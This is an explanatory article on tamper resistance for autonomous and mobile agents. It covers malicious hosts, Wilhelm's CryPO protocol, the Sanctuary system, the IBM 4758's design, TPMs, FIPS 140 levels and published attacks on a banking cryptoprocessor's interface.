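# Tamper Resistance for Autonomous Agents: Secure Processors, Erasure of Secrets and Proof of Location

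## What does it mean to protect a program from the machine it runs on?

Tamper resistance is a device's ability to withstand someone who has physical access to it and wants to read or change its contents. Bank cards and the SIM cards in mobile phones depend on it. It also matters for autonomous agents, which are programs that act for an owner, or for themselves, without step-by-step direction. The computer an agent runs on is often in somebody else's hands, such as those of a cloud company, a merchant, or an enemy who has found the hardware. Safeguards include processors that keep code and keys inside a sealed boundary, circuits that destroy a processor's secrets when sensors detect an intrusion, and protocols that let a distant owner check roughly where a device is.

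Most computer security protects computers from the programs they run. A web browser, for example, runs code written by strangers, and its designers worry about what that code might do to the computer. The reverse worry, about what the computer might do to the code, is called the malicious-host problem. Researchers took it up in the 1990s, when many of them expected "mobile agents" to move from server to server across the internet, running errands for their owners. That expectation faded, but the analysis of what a host can do to a program has held up well.

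### Owner, agent, host and maker

The owner is the party the agent runs for. The agent is the program's code, data and current state (what it has collected so far and which instruction comes next). The host is the machine the agent runs on and, by extension, whoever controls that machine. If the host contains special hardware, there is a fourth party, the maker. The maker builds the hardware and vouches for it to the owner, who is usually too far away to inspect it.

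In an ordinary online shop, the customer's half of the software runs on the customer's own computer. Wilhelm, Staamann and Buttyán point out in *On the Problem of Trust in Mobile Agent Systems* (1998) that the customer therefore takes for granted that the code runs correctly, that it runs at most once, and that the clock is about right. A customer who instead sends the program to run on the merchant's computer loses all of these assurances.

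### What a host can do

A processor has to read instructions in order to execute them, so the host's most basic power is to read. Jansen and Karygiannis (1999), in *Mobile Agent Security*, a guide for the US standards institute NIST, warn that a host can monitor every instruction an agent executes and all the data it produces there, as well as any unencrypted data it brings. A host can also draw conclusions from its traffic. If the agent contacts a travel agency, its owner will probably be away from home soon, which is of interest to burglars. (NIST withdrew the guide in 2018 on the ground that computing had become far more complex than the setting it described.)

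The host can also change the program. *Security for Mobile Agents*, by Farmer, Guttman and Swarup, gives the example of an agent that visits the servers of two competing airlines, compares fares and books the better flight. The second airline can find its rival's fares in the agent's memory and raise them, or make the program jump straight to the branch that books its own flight. The first airline can change the number of seats to be booked from two to 100, so that the agent fills the rival's cheap flight with passengers who don't exist and real customers have to come back to the first airline.

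A host can also attack an agent more subtly, by restarting it. Wilhelm and colleagues describe a host that cannot understand the agent's code or data, but feeds it invented inputs, watches how it reacts, resets it to its initial state and tries again. After enough rounds, the host may learn what it could not find by inspection. Returning a program or its stored data to an earlier state is called replay, or rollback. It is harmful because an agent often relies on its memory to behave correctly, for instance on a record that it has already paid.

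A host can copy an agent, and Farmer and colleagues concluded that nobody can reliably tell the clone from the original, since both have the same code and signed data and a host may have altered the rest. A host can also move an agent, or a copy of it, to a machine in a place where the owner would not have let it run. It can stop the program, or delay a market order until the good price has gone.

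Farmer and colleagues thought an owner might catch a clumsy cheating host by running test programs on it. A careful host would interfere only in unusual but important cases, which test programs are unlikely to trigger. Checking the real work is no easier, because an owner who already knew the right answer would have had no reason to send the agent.

### Where encryption and signatures stop helping

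Cryptography solves part of this, and what follows relies on a few of its tools. In symmetric encryption, the same key encrypts and decrypts a message, so the two sides must share it beforehand. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Any change to the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. The holder of a private key can also digitally sign a message, and anyone with the public key can then check who signed it and that it has not changed since. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular party or device. In challenge and response, a verifier sends a fresh random number and the other side returns it signed. A correct reply shows that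 the other side has access to the private key now and is not replaying an old answer.

An owner can use these tools to encrypt an agent in transit and to sign its code. Farmer and colleagues count both among the easy parts of the problem. But encryption protects a program only until it runs, because the host has to decrypt the code to execute it and can then read it in memory. Giving the agent its own key does not help, because the key would be in the same memory, where the host could read it too.

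Code signing does not protect an agent from a malicious host. A signature identifies the signer and shows that the code arrived intact, but it does not show whether the host is trustworthy. The host may run genuine code on a doctored interpreter that produces false results. The author also cannot sign in advance the parts of an agent that are meant to change as it works, and Jansen and Karygiannis knew of no general way to detect malicious changes to those parts. An agent can still encrypt what it collects under its owner's public key, so that hosts it visits later cannot read the results. This works only for data the agent will not need again before it returns home.

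### How far software alone can go

Ideally, a program would run while still encrypted. Sander and Tschudin (1998), in *Protecting Mobile Agents Against Malicious Hosts*, showed that this is possible for programs that compute polynomials, with the host working on a function it cannot read. An IBM paper, *Cryptographic security for mobile code*, describes the limits of this approach, which covers only cases where the owner alone learns the result. If the host is to receive some output, as a merchant must, the scheme needs at least a minimally trusted third party. Fully homomorphic encryption has since allowed general computation on encrypted data, but it is slow. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, needed 544 seconds on one H100, a data-centre chip, to generate a single token (a word or piece of a word) with GPT-2 small, a language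 model from 2019. Processing a prompt can be much faster. You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, put 128 encrypted tokens through the larger Llama-3-8B in 25.3 seconds on eight H100s. Kanpak and Unat protect the user's text, but their server holds the model itself unencrypted. They also assume that the server snoops but otherwise follows the protocol.

Obfuscation protects the program itself by rewriting its code so that it still works but reveals nothing beyond its outputs. Theorists have proved that this ideal is impossible for some programs. A weaker version, which makes scrambled copies of two equivalent programs indistinguishable, is possible under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption but remains far from everyday use. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) presents its construction as an advance towards practicality, and the 2026 roadmap for PSE's *Machina iO*,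 a project to build a working system, still lists 64-bit obfuscation as a goal. Even perfect obfuscation would leave the host able to copy and restart the program. *On Best-Possible One-Time Programs* (Gupte, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that no ordinary software can run once and then become useless, since the user can copy it first. Quantum states offer a partial way around this, but not for programs that always give the same output for the same input. For the programs people run in practice, preventing replay requires either hardware that the host cannot duplicate or reset, or someone elsewhere who keeps count of the runs.

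### What sealed hardware can and cannot promise

A secure cryptoprocessor is a chip or module that runs code and uses keys inside a protected boundary and never releases the keys. The host may own the device but can interact with the program inside only through a narrow interface. Wilhelm and colleagues built their 1998 protocol around a complete computer of this kind, which the merchant buys and the maker certifies.

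We can judge such a box by three separate goals. Integrity means that the program runs as written, on data nobody has improperly altered. Secrecy means that the host cannot learn what the owner wants hidden. Availability means that the program runs when the owner needs it. Some applications need only integrity. For example, vote-counting code can be public, as long as nobody can change it. Secrecy is hard to sustain without integrity, because a host that can alter a program can usually make it print its secrets.

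Sealed hardware can protect a program's integrity and secrecy but not its availability, because the host controls the power supply and the network cable. An owner has to plan for availability separately, for example by running the agent with several hosts at once, which also puts its secrets on more hosts' machines. Protecting integrity doesn't guarantee correct answers either, because the host still supplies much of what the program receives from outside. If the host supplies a false price, the program's answer will be wrong even if it calculates correctly.

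### Evident, resistant, responsive

Older papers often call such hardware "tamper-proof", which overstates its security, since an attacker with enough time, skill and equipment can get into any device. Wilhelm and colleagues use the term but concede that a determined operator might break in. They aimed to make a break-in cost more than it could earn.

Careful writers distinguish three properties. A tamper-evident device shows that tampering took place, as a torn seal does. A tamper-resistant device makes tampering hard, for instance by burying the chip in tough resin. A tamper-responsive device detects tampering and reacts, usually by erasing its keys (zeroisation). Which property an owner needs depends largely on how far away the device is. A torn seal is useful only if someone inspects it, and the owner of a remote agent cannot. Resistance delays an attacker for a time that depends on the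 attacker's budget. Response can leave the attacker with nothing if the sensors detect the attack and the erasure finishes, but a false alarm also destroys an honest user's keys.

Nick Szabo's *Proplets* gives an early description of tamper response. Proplets are small electromechanical devices that record their owner and their position in space and time. Each contains computing modules that nobody can read or control by force. Depending on how severe the tampering is, a module shuts down, erases itself or self-destructs. Machinery can also be made to depend on these modules. If an engine needs a firing sequence that only its proplet supplies, it won't run for a thief who cuts the proplet out. A proplet can also have guest modules, which store the data and programs of someone other than the owner and which the owner cannot open. Guest modules address the malicious-host problem, with the device's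 owner as the host.

The essay is a sketch and doesn't explain how the sensors would work. It also relies on a trusted third party, which Szabo calls a security hole that designers choose to overlook. The manufacturers of proplets pick the ownership registry that each device will treat as authoritative and program in the rules it follows, so buyers of sealed hardware still have to trust its maker.

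### A shopping agent, a drone and a wallet

Wilhelm and colleagues consider a shopping agent running on a merchant's server. It carries details of several payment methods, and the merchant should learn at most one of them, and only if the agent buys. The owner may also have set a maximum price, and a merchant who can read it has an incentive to charge that much. Running the agent inside sealed hardware hides the cards and the price but does not by itself stop replay. The merchant could keep a copy of the encrypted agent as it arrived, let it run and pay, and then load the stored copy and ask for a different card. The stored copy would contain no trace of the first run, so the hardware has to keep a record of it.

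A captured drone is a harsher case, because its owner controls the hardware only until it comes down. The capturer can then take it to a laboratory, cut its power and work on it for months. The owner can no longer keep the program running or inspect a seal. Only the contents of memory are still worth protecting, including radio keys, planned routes and perhaps the software that recognises targets. The design of the rest of the fleet matters as much as the strength of the casing. If every drone carries the same key, opening one exposes all of them, whereas a separate key for each confines the loss to one aircraft. Of the three properties, tamper response fits this case best, and tamper resistance helps by giving the drone time to finish erasing its secrets.

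The third case is an AI agent that holds the keys to money, such as one that trades cryptocurrency. It authorises payments with a private key, and anyone who copies the key can spend the funds, usually with no bank to reverse the transfer. Farmer and colleagues avoided this risk by having their airline agent only reserve the seats, leaving the owner to pay from home. That arrangement doesn't work for an AI agent meant to act without its owner. Some developers therefore run such agents in enclaves, regions of an ordinary processor isolated from the rest of the machine's software, so that the server's operator cannot read the key. But the host may still be able to roll back or restart the agent. If the agent keeps its own tally against a daily spending limit, a rollback resets the tally to zero. A host that can restart the agent at will can also keep rewording the same request until the agent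 signs.

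## How could a sealed computer carry a program safely onto someone else's premises?

Sealed hardware on a merchant's premises is of no use to an agent that the merchant can read before it reaches the hardware. Wilhelm and colleagues addressed this with a protocol called CryPO ("cryptographically protected objects"), which covers the agent both in transit and after it arrives. It is the fullest of the early answers to the malicious-host problem.

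### A computer that keeps its own key

The host connects an ordinary computer to the maker's sealed one, which has its own processor, memory and permanent storage. The sealed computer's operating system controls everything that goes in or out and keeps the agents inside from interfering with one another. From outside, the host can load agents, remove them, exchange messages with them and check which ones are running.

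The program's safety depends on a private key that nobody knows, including the maker and the host who paid for the device. The device generates the key itself, so the key never exists anywhere else. Anyone who supplied all the randomness used to generate the key could work it out, so Wilhelm's doctoral thesis, *A Technical Approach to Privacy Based on Mobile Agents* (1999), proposed that the device combine random inputs from several parties, such as the maker, the host and an independent third party. The key is then secret as long as one of the inputs is.

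If a key exists only inside one device and that device breaks, everything encrypted to the key is lost. Wilhelm suggested splitting the key among several escrow agencies (trusted parties that each hold one piece), so that a minimum number of them could rebuild it and re-encrypt the data for a replacement device. But enough agencies acting together could also recover the key without touching the device.

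### Sending the agent

The maker signs a certificate listing the device's type, guarantees and public key. The host registers this certificate and its own network address with a broker, a directory service. The broker can send a challenge through the host to confirm that the host has the device it advertises.

An owner who wants to deal with this host gets the certificate from the broker, checks the maker's signature and decides whether that type of device is good enough. If it is, the owner encrypts the agent with the device's public key and sends it to the host. The host cannot read the file, and the only useful thing it can do with it is load it into the device. The device decrypts the agent, checks that it arrived undamaged and starts it. The agent can then negotiate with the merchant's software. When it has finished, it sends its owner a message, returns to its owner in encrypted form,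 or moves on to another sealed device, encrypted with that device's key.

In the 1998 version, the owner attached a fixed, well-known pattern to the agent before encrypting it, and the device checked for damage by looking for that pattern after decrypting it. Wilhelm's thesis replaced the pattern with a hash of the whole agent, which is a better test because a fixed pattern may survive a change elsewhere in the file.

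Inside the device, an agent can keep its own secret key, which is impossible on an ordinary host. It can therefore sign messages, read encrypted replies and check whom it is dealing with.

### The six guarantees

Wilhelm and colleagues listed what the device must enforce for a shopping agent to be safe:

1. The device never discloses an agent's code.
2. Outsiders can reach an agent's data only through the agent's own interface. If the interface offers no way to read an item, they can at most infer it from the agent's other responses.
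3. The device runs the agent exactly as its code prescribes.
4. An agent leaves the device only in encrypted form. Before it leaves, the device shows it the certificate of the intended receiver, and the agent can refuse to go.
5. The device has a clock that is accurate to within several seconds, and it warns the agent if it could not establish the time.
6. The device keeps a small amount of permanent storage for an agent for a fixed period, even after the host has removed the agent.

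The rule about leaving protects an agent against being moved to a machine its owner would not have chosen. It also lets the owner fix a route in advance, because each device has a unique public key and the agent can carry a list of approved devices and refuse any other destination. An agent without such a list has to judge unfamiliar certificates itself. Wilhelm thought this would be daunting and suggested that outside experts could grade the devices. But a certificate doesn't show where a device is, so nothing in the protocol stops the host from moving the whole device to another building or country.

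Some of the rules can vary between devices. In the thesis version, the host chooses a policy (a written set of rules), and the device signs it if it can enforce it. The device will then not sign a weaker policy, at least until the first one expires, so the host cannot loosen the rules after agents have arrived.

Wilhelm also described how two people could use a sealed device to learn which of them is richer without revealing how much they have. Both first study the code of a small program that compares two numbers and reports only which is larger. Each then sends the device an agent carrying a figure for that person's wealth and a hash of the approved program. The agents hand over their figures only if the device confirms that the comparison program has that hash. Neither person needs to trust the other or the owner of the device, but both have to trust its maker.

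### Reloading a saved copy

The first four guarantees do not stop a merchant from reloading a saved copy of the encrypted shopping agent to get a second card number. The merchant does not break the seal, and the device runs the program correctly both times.

The remedy uses both the clock and the permanent storage. The owner gives the agent a deadline, say noon on Friday. On arrival the agent checks that the device's clock is reliable and that the deadline has not passed, and stops if either check fails. It then looks for its identity in the permanent storage. If it finds an entry, it has run there before and stops. If not, it stores its identity and deadline and starts shopping. If the merchant loads the saved copy on Wednesday, the copy finds the entry and stops. If the merchant waits until Saturday, the device may have deleted the entry, but the copy stops because its deadline has passed.

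The device needs both the storage and the deadline. The storage stops the merchant from reloading the agent before Friday, and the deadline lets the device safely delete entries so that it doesn't eventually run out of room.

The agent also has to write its entry before it releases a card number, because otherwise the merchant could cut the power between the two steps. But this means that a power failure at the wrong moment ends an honest user's purchase. Wilhelm and colleagues therefore offered a less strict variant in which the agent stores the payment method it has chosen. It can then run again, but it will always release the same card, so the merchant learns nothing new.

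The device's clock has to be as trustworthy as its storage, because a host that could turn the clock back might revive an expired agent whose entry the device had already deleted. In Wilhelm's thesis, the device gets the time from a trusted server by challenge and response, accurate to within the time the exchange takes. Wilhelm assumed that nobody would delay the answer on purpose, but this assumption is weak when the device's only network connection runs through the host, which could delay the answer itself.

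Storage was a problem in 1999. Wilhelm calculated that ten new entries a second, each of 512 bytes and lasting ten hours on average, would need about 180 megabytes, more than he expected the memory chips inside such a device to hold. He proposed keeping the entries on the host's own disk. The device would keep a short digest of them to detect whether the host had altered the entries or supplied an old version, and if so, the device would stop working.

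The remedy limits an agent to one run on one device. It doesn't enforce a budget across several merchants, each with its own device, because no device has access to the others' records. To enforce such a budget, Wilhelm's agents report to a logging server that the owner trusts, so they need a network connection while they run. The owner also has to write the agent carefully, because if it will consider any number of offers, a merchant can start high and lower the price until the agent accepts, coming close to the secret maximum without breaking any of the six guarantees.

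### Trusting the maker instead

Two years after the first paper, Wilhelm, Staamann and Buttyán distinguished two approaches to trust in *A Pessimistic Approach to Trust in Mobile Agent Platforms*. The optimistic approach assumes good behaviour and punishes breaches afterwards, while the pessimistic approach tries to make breaches impossible. They preferred the pessimistic approach because breaches of confidentiality are hard to discover, often committed by a single employee, and sometimes impossible to repair.

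But CryPO's pessimistic approach to trust covers only the host. The owner still has to trust the maker to design and build the device properly. Its designers knew of no way to enforce that, and they accepted that, in theory, the scheme just replaces one trusted party with another.

They gave four reasons why it was still worth trusting a device's maker instead of its host. A maker specialises in security and understands pitfalls that a shopkeeper does not. There would be perhaps several hundred makers, compared with several million hosts, so expert inspectors could check the makers. Building the devices is difficult enough that only large companies would attempt it, and such companies have a reputation to protect. The maker also has no use for the data, because somebody else operates the device and the maker has no connection to it.

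The argument about incentives looks the weakest of the four. A host could bribe the maker to supply a faulty device. Wilhelm and colleagues mention this in a footnote and leave it to criminal investigators. The thesis adds that a maker could sell the data to the host's competitors. The argument from small numbers also has a weakness. According to the thesis, three companies controlled more than 80% of the smart-card market at the time. Three companies are easy to inspect, but a mistake at any of them affects many owners.

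Wilhelm wanted the maker to be supervised. In his design, a small permanent program in the device installs new system software only if the maker and enough outside auditors have signed it. The auditors keep a copy of each version, which they can examine later if they have no time at once, and they occasionally open a randomly chosen device to check the permanent program. Wilhelm conceded that a determined maker could still hide a back door in the hardware or in deliberately obscure code, but the audits would make this expensive and would leave evidence for a later prosecution.

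The arrangement is most attractive to an unknown merchant. Customers have no reason to trust a new company, and it can't earn a reputation until some of them do. If it buys a device from a well-known maker, it can rely on the maker's reputation instead. But these small companies might find the device and its maintenance hard to afford.

### If the host opens the device

Wilhelm and colleagues accepted that a determined host might get into the device and obtain its private key. The host could then run an ordinary computer while showing customers the genuine certificate. Every owner's check would succeed, and the host could read and alter every agent it received. The damage would be limited to agents sent to that device, since every device has a different key.

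A 1998 proposal was to keep the sealed machine under continuous video surveillance, as banks do with cash machines, and have the maker or an independent organisation carry out surprise inspections. Inspections would limit how long a host could profit from a break-in, and a broken seal would be good evidence in court. If the hardware failed, the scheme would therefore rely on the optimistic approach of detecting and punishing abuse afterwards. This works only for attacks that leave marks. Wilhelm noted in the thesis that an attacker can sometimes extract secrets without opening the device, through its electromagnetic emissions or flaws in its protocols. An inspector would then find the seal intact even though the host already had the key.

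Wilhelm and colleagues never tested any of this in practice. As late as 2000 they described their ideas as purely conceptual, although secure coprocessors were already on sale.

### Sanctuary: avoiding bad hosts and detecting cheats

Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, were building a working system for mobile agents. In *Security in the Sanctuary System*, Hohlfeld, Ojha and Yee (2002) assumed that an agent cannot securely hide keys from the server it runs on. They aimed to keep agents away from untrustworthy servers and, where that was impossible, to detect tampering afterwards.

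To avoid bad servers, an agent reads security attribute certificates. An ordinary certificate links a key to a name, but these link a key to security facts, for example that a particular firm tried to break into the server and what it found. Different authorities can issue them, and the owner sets a policy on which authority to believe about which fact. The certificates expire instead of being revoked. Hohlfeld and colleagues thought a lifetime of a day or more was reasonable, because people need time to find and exploit a flaw, except when software can exploit the flaw automatically. They also acknowledged that the certificates were of limited use so far, since few independent standards existed for evaluating a server's security.

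To detect tampering, Sanctuary keeps a log of the agent's partial results that is forward-secure, meaning that someone who steals the current key cannot forge earlier entries. Wilhelm's thesis explains a simple version that Yee had devised earlier. The agent starts with a secret key k₁, which its owner also knows. At the first server, it uses k₁ to compute a tag for the result, a short code that nobody can produce without the key. It then calculates the next key as k₂ = f(k₁), where f is easy to compute but impractical to reverse, and erases k₁. The second server sees only k₂, so it cannot change the first server's entry without invalidating its tag. When the agent returns, the owner recalculates all the keys from k₁ and checks every tag.

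Suppose an agent collects fares from airlines A, B, C and D, in that order. If only B is dishonest, it can't alter A's fare, because A's key is gone, and it can't alter C's, because it never sees the agent again. But if B and D work together, B can keep a copy of k₂ and calculate k₃ from it, and D, which now has the log, can use k₃ to replace C's fare with a worse one. Hohlfeld and colleagues therefore promised to detect tampering only when there is a single malicious server on the route. They recommended sending the agent through a trusted server between any two doubtful ones, where it can check the log before continuing, although this makes the journey longer.

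The scheme also fails if old keys survive. Sanctuary is written in Java, which manages memory automatically and may leave stray copies of data behind. The team therefore wrote the key-handling code in C so it could control where the keys were stored and keep them from being copied to disk.

Even a perfect log protects less than a sealed device. It protects results that honest servers have already recorded, but a server can still enter a false result. It also does not stop a server from reading the agent's memory. Wilhelm's thesis argues that methods which only detect tampering cannot keep secrets, and that they deter cheating only if someone can punish it. In the shopping example, the owner might learn that a merchant had interfered, but the merchant would already have both card numbers.

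Sanctuary's third idea was to give agents authority without giving them keys worth stealing. An owner normally gives a program authority by issuing it a key, and whoever copies the key gets the authority. Sanctuary instead gives each agent a "natural name", a hash of the parts that never change during its life: its basic code, its fixed data and settings, its owner's public key and a serial number. The owner signs a certificate granting rights to that name, and a server can check the name by hashing the agent that has arrived. As Yee puts it in *Bennet's Research Summary*, an attacker cannot steal a key that doesn't exist. The name doesn't cover the parts that change, so a dishonest server can falsify an agent's memory and send the agent on under a name that is still correct.

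According to the grant abstract on Grantome, a website that lists research grants, the "sanctuary" in the Sanctuary project's original plan was a secure coprocessor inside the server, and the cryptographic methods were for servers without one. By the end of 2004, Yee reported an early test version of the agent server that ran both on an ordinary workstation and inside a secure coprocessor card. He treated such a card as one of several reasons to trust a server, alongside armed guards and regular security audits. An agent could then choose between a server with a sealed card and one with a good audit record, depending on what its owner trusted.

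## What is inside a secure cryptoprocessor, and how has it been defeated?

Wilhelm's sealed computer remained a design, but IBM was selling a card that did much of what the design called for. The IBM 4758, released in August 1997, is a small, complete computer on a circuit board that plugs into an ordinary server. Its designers published its workings in unusual detail, and researchers then spent years attacking it, so it is a good example of what such a device contains and what can go wrong with it.

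### Dyad and the IBM 4758

IBM had been building prototype secure coprocessors since the 1980s. Dyad, a project at Carnegie Mellon University, explored what such hardware could do beyond encryption. Tygar and Yee listed five uses: checking public workstations for tampering, keeping logs that intruders cannot edit, preventing software copying, holding electronic money without a central server, and enforcing electronic contracts. Electronic money on an ordinary computer is open to replay, in which a user spends the money and then restores a saved copy of the old balance. If the balance exists only inside a sealed coprocessor, the user has no saved copy to restore, and forcing the device to reset erases the balance.

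Tygar and Yee treated physical security as an axiom, much as cryptographers assume that certain problems are too hard to solve. Because sealed electronics have trouble getting rid of heat, the packaging of the time limited the protected part to about one circuit board, but Tygar and Yee thought future techniques might allow more. Yee's page *Secure Coprocessors Research* mentions adapting an operating system kernel to prototype hardware. According to Smith and Weingart's *Building a high-performance, programmable secure coprocessor* (1999), Yee's study built on IBM's Citadel prototype.

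The 4758 was a product based on this research. It has a 486 processor (a desktop chip of the early 1990s), circuits that speed up encryption, a random-number generator and two kinds of permanent storage. Its most sensitive secrets are in a small battery-powered memory, which the card erases when its sensors detect an intrusion. Everything else is in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. An attacker who breaks the card open can read the flash, so the card encrypts any secrets it stores there with a key from the battery-powered memory.

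### A lock that turns one way

The card's software has four layers. The first, a start-up program named Miniboot 0, is in memory that nobody can rewrite. The other three are in flash memory and consist of an update program named Miniboot 1, an operating system, and one application, which could be an owner's agent.

When the card starts, Miniboot 0 checks itself and Miniboot 1, then hands over control. Miniboot 1 checks the operating system and the application before it hands over control. These checks use short checksums that catch random storage errors. They would not stop an attacker who could rewrite the flash, because the attacker could rewrite the checksums too. A separate small chip keeps attackers out by controlling access to the memory.

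Smith and Weingart designed this device assuming that any rewritable software might behave as badly as possible. Suppose the operating system's owner sends out a repair for a security hole. After installing the repair, the device signs a receipt with its private key. If the faulty system could read that key, a receipt does not prove that the repair was installed, since an attacker may have copied the key earlier and forged the receipt.

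The chip keeps a number called the ratchet, which starts at 0 after a restart. Each software layer can raise it before handing control to the next layer, and only a restart can lower it. Four pages of battery-backed memory hold secrets for proving the card's identity, and each page becomes inaccessible once the ratchet passes that page's level.

| Software running | Who can replace it | Ratchet level | Secret pages within reach |
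|---|---|---|---|
| Miniboot 0 | nobody | 0 | 0, 1, 2 and 3 |
| Miniboot 1 | IBM | 1 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Operating system, starting up | its owner | 2 | 2 and 3 |
| Application, starting up | its owner | 3 | 3 |
| Application, running | its owner | 4 | none |

From level 2 upwards, the chip also blocks any attempt to rewrite program code. A restart restores the highest privilege but also forces the processor to begin again with Miniboot 0, so an attacker can't run hostile code with that privilege.

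The designers rejected two other ways for the chip to recognise good code. One was for the code to send the chip a password, but they doubted they could hide it from hostile software. The other was for the chip to watch which instructions the processor was fetching, but this needed complicated circuitry, and hostile code might have fooled the chip by calling a trusted routine. The ratchet only requires trust to fall steadily after start-up, so a card whose operating system goes wrong while running cannot recover until it restarts.

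### Who may change the code

Wilhelm wanted outside auditors to approve new system software. IBM instead gave each software layer its own owner, because application developers, operating system developers and IBM might not trust one another. Cards leave the factory with only the Miniboot layers, and customers load the rest on site. IBM registers the owners of operating systems, and each of them registers the owners of applications. An owner signs updates to its layer, and Miniboot 1 checks the signature against the public key already stored there.

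Lower layers control higher ones, so if a bank runs a payment program on another firm's operating system, a malicious update to that system could read the bank's keys. When the bank loads its program, it therefore sets a rule to accept all later updates to the layers beneath, none, or only those it has countersigned. If an update breaks the rule, the card may still install it but destroys the bank's secrets in the same step. The rule also covers IBM's updates to Miniboot 1, so IBM cannot use an update to read the keys as long as the Miniboot already on the card is not malicious. Dyer, Lindemann, Perez and colleagues (2001), in *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor*, recall that several developers asked why the card offered options when only one made sense, but each had a different option in mind.

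A blank or damaged layer holds no key to check a signature against, so the owner of the layer beneath vouches for the new owner's key. Because this could serve as a back door, the card wipes the secrets of the blank or damaged layer, and those of any layer above it, in the same step.

These rules do not protect against a dishonest factory. Smith and Weingart suggested that buyers who distrust the factory open and examine a sample of cards, accept only cards that also carry a certificate from an authority they choose, and have each card replace its factory key after delivery.

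### Proving which program is running

As in Wilhelm's design, each card generates its own key pair and the maker certifies the public half. Smith (2002), in *Outbound Authentication for Programmable Secure Coprocessors*, explains why the card can't rely on that one private key to sign its messages. Suppose a card runs a flawed version 1 of a program and then a repaired version 2. If both versions can use the same key, an outsider can't distinguish version 2 from version 1 pretending to be version 2. If version 2 is the flawed one instead, a signed update command for it casts doubt on every card, because any of them may have installed it. The risk was practical, since developers wanted to switch back and forth between an ordinary operating system and one with debugging tools that can look inside the application.

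IBM's solution was to tie keys to software. When a layer's code changes, the layer beneath creates a new key pair for it, signs a certificate that identifies the new version, and deletes the old private key. The certificates form a chain back to the factory that lists every version that could have had access to the current secrets. An outsider can read the chain and decide whether every entry is acceptable. The chain shortens only after the card deletes the operating system and the application with all their secrets. The first model of the card recorded only changes to IBM's own layer, and Model 2 did the same for the other two layers. Remote attestation of enclaves also relies on binding a key to the code that can use it.

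### The Trusted Platform Module

*Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* (2020), gives the price of the IBM 4765, a successor to the 4758, as $2,000. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which Windows 11 requires, is far cheaper. It stores keys and records which software the computer has started, but it does not run the owner's programs.

The record is in registers that go back to a fixed value, usually zero, when the computer restarts. Software can't write to them directly. It can only add a measurement, which is the hash of a component that is about to run, and the TPM applies this rule:

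new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Here H is a hash function and ‖ joins the two items end to end. The firmware measures the boot loader before starting it, the boot loader measures the operating system, and so on.

A toy version of the register multiplies its old value by 31, adds the new measurement and keeps the last three digits, instead of hashing. If the firmware, boot loader and operating system have the measurements 214, 530 and 871, the register goes from 0 to 214, then to 164 (31 × 214 + 530 = 7,164) and finally to 955 (31 × 164 + 871 = 5,955). If someone alters the boot loader so that its measurement is 118, the register goes to 214, then to 752 and finally to 183. The final value is different even though the operating system is the same. An attacker could easily find an extra measurement that brings the toy register back to 955, but nobody has a practical way to do that with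 a real hash function.

The first measurement has to come from code that nothing has measured, so an attacker who controls that code can falsify the whole record. Measuring also doesn't prevent bad software from starting. With secure boot, the firmware refuses to start a component that lacks an acceptable signature.

The record becomes useful through sealing. The TPM encrypts data and will decrypt it later only if certain conditions hold, such as the registers having particular values or the user entering the right PIN. No other TPM can decrypt it. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, protects its disk key this way. If someone tampers with the boot loader, the register values change and the TPM does not release the key. A legitimate update can have the same effect, which is one reason users need a recovery key. Once the TPM has released the disk key, the key is in the computer's ordinary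 memory, where the TPM no longer protects it.

Two devices related to the TPM are common in phones and cards. A secure element is a single smartcard-type chip that stores keys and runs small programs for payments or identifying a subscriber to a mobile network. A phone enclave is a separate protected processor that protects the passcode, fingerprint data and encryption keys.

### What a FIPS certificate covers

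Buyers cannot test such devices themselves, so they rely on certificates. The main standard is FIPS 140, which the US government requires for its own cryptographic equipment. The current version, FIPS 140-3, took effect in September 2019 and takes most of its content from the international standard ISO 19790. It has four levels, with these main physical demands:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
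| 1 | Ordinary production-quality components, with no special protection |
| 2 | An opaque casing with seals, coatings or locks that show tampering |
| 3 | A strong casing or hard coating, erasure of secrets when someone opens a cover or door, and protection against (or testing under) abnormal temperature and voltage |
| 4 | A sensing envelope that detects penetration from any side and triggers erasure, active protection against abnormal temperature and voltage, and defences against deliberately induced faults |

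Laboratories no longer test new modules against FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard. NIST set 21 September 2026 as the date for moving the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to its historical list. Agencies may keep using modules on that list in existing systems but are not supposed to buy them for new ones.

The 4758 earned the first Level 4 certificate under the original standard in November 1998, a process Smith, Perez and colleagues describe in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*. The gap between Levels 3 and 4 is large because, as Anderson explains, IBM engineers had proposed six levels and the standard adopted only the first three and the sixth, which became Level 4. Many good commercial products fell in that gap, and experts could often break Level 3 devices easily, sometimes with only a Swiss army knife.

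A certificate may also cover less than the buyer thinks. The 4758's certificate covered the hardware and the basic software, but not the banking application that most customers ran on it. Anderson mentions a smartcard whose operating system had a high rating even though the chip had no real defence against probing.

### Attacks through the programming interface

Anderson's group at Cambridge worked on the 4758 from 2000 to 2005 and never found a way to attack its hardware, but they did find attacks on its software. Most customers ran IBM's Common Cryptographic Architecture, a banking application that checks PINs and manages keys for cash machines. It takes commands from the bank's computers and never reveals a key or PIN directly. Mike Bond and Anderson found that someone with access to one of those computers could send a series of permitted commands that together leaked keys or PINs.

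The designers assumed that if each command was safe, any sequence of commands would be too. Many of the flaws came from compatibility with older and weaker equipment. In late 2001 Bond and Richard Clayton extracted a strong encryption key from a 4758 with about 20 minutes' access to the device, a $995 circuit board and roughly two days of computing. The attack required one particular key-loading permission, so it was mainly a threat from insiders. IBM changed the application early in 2002.

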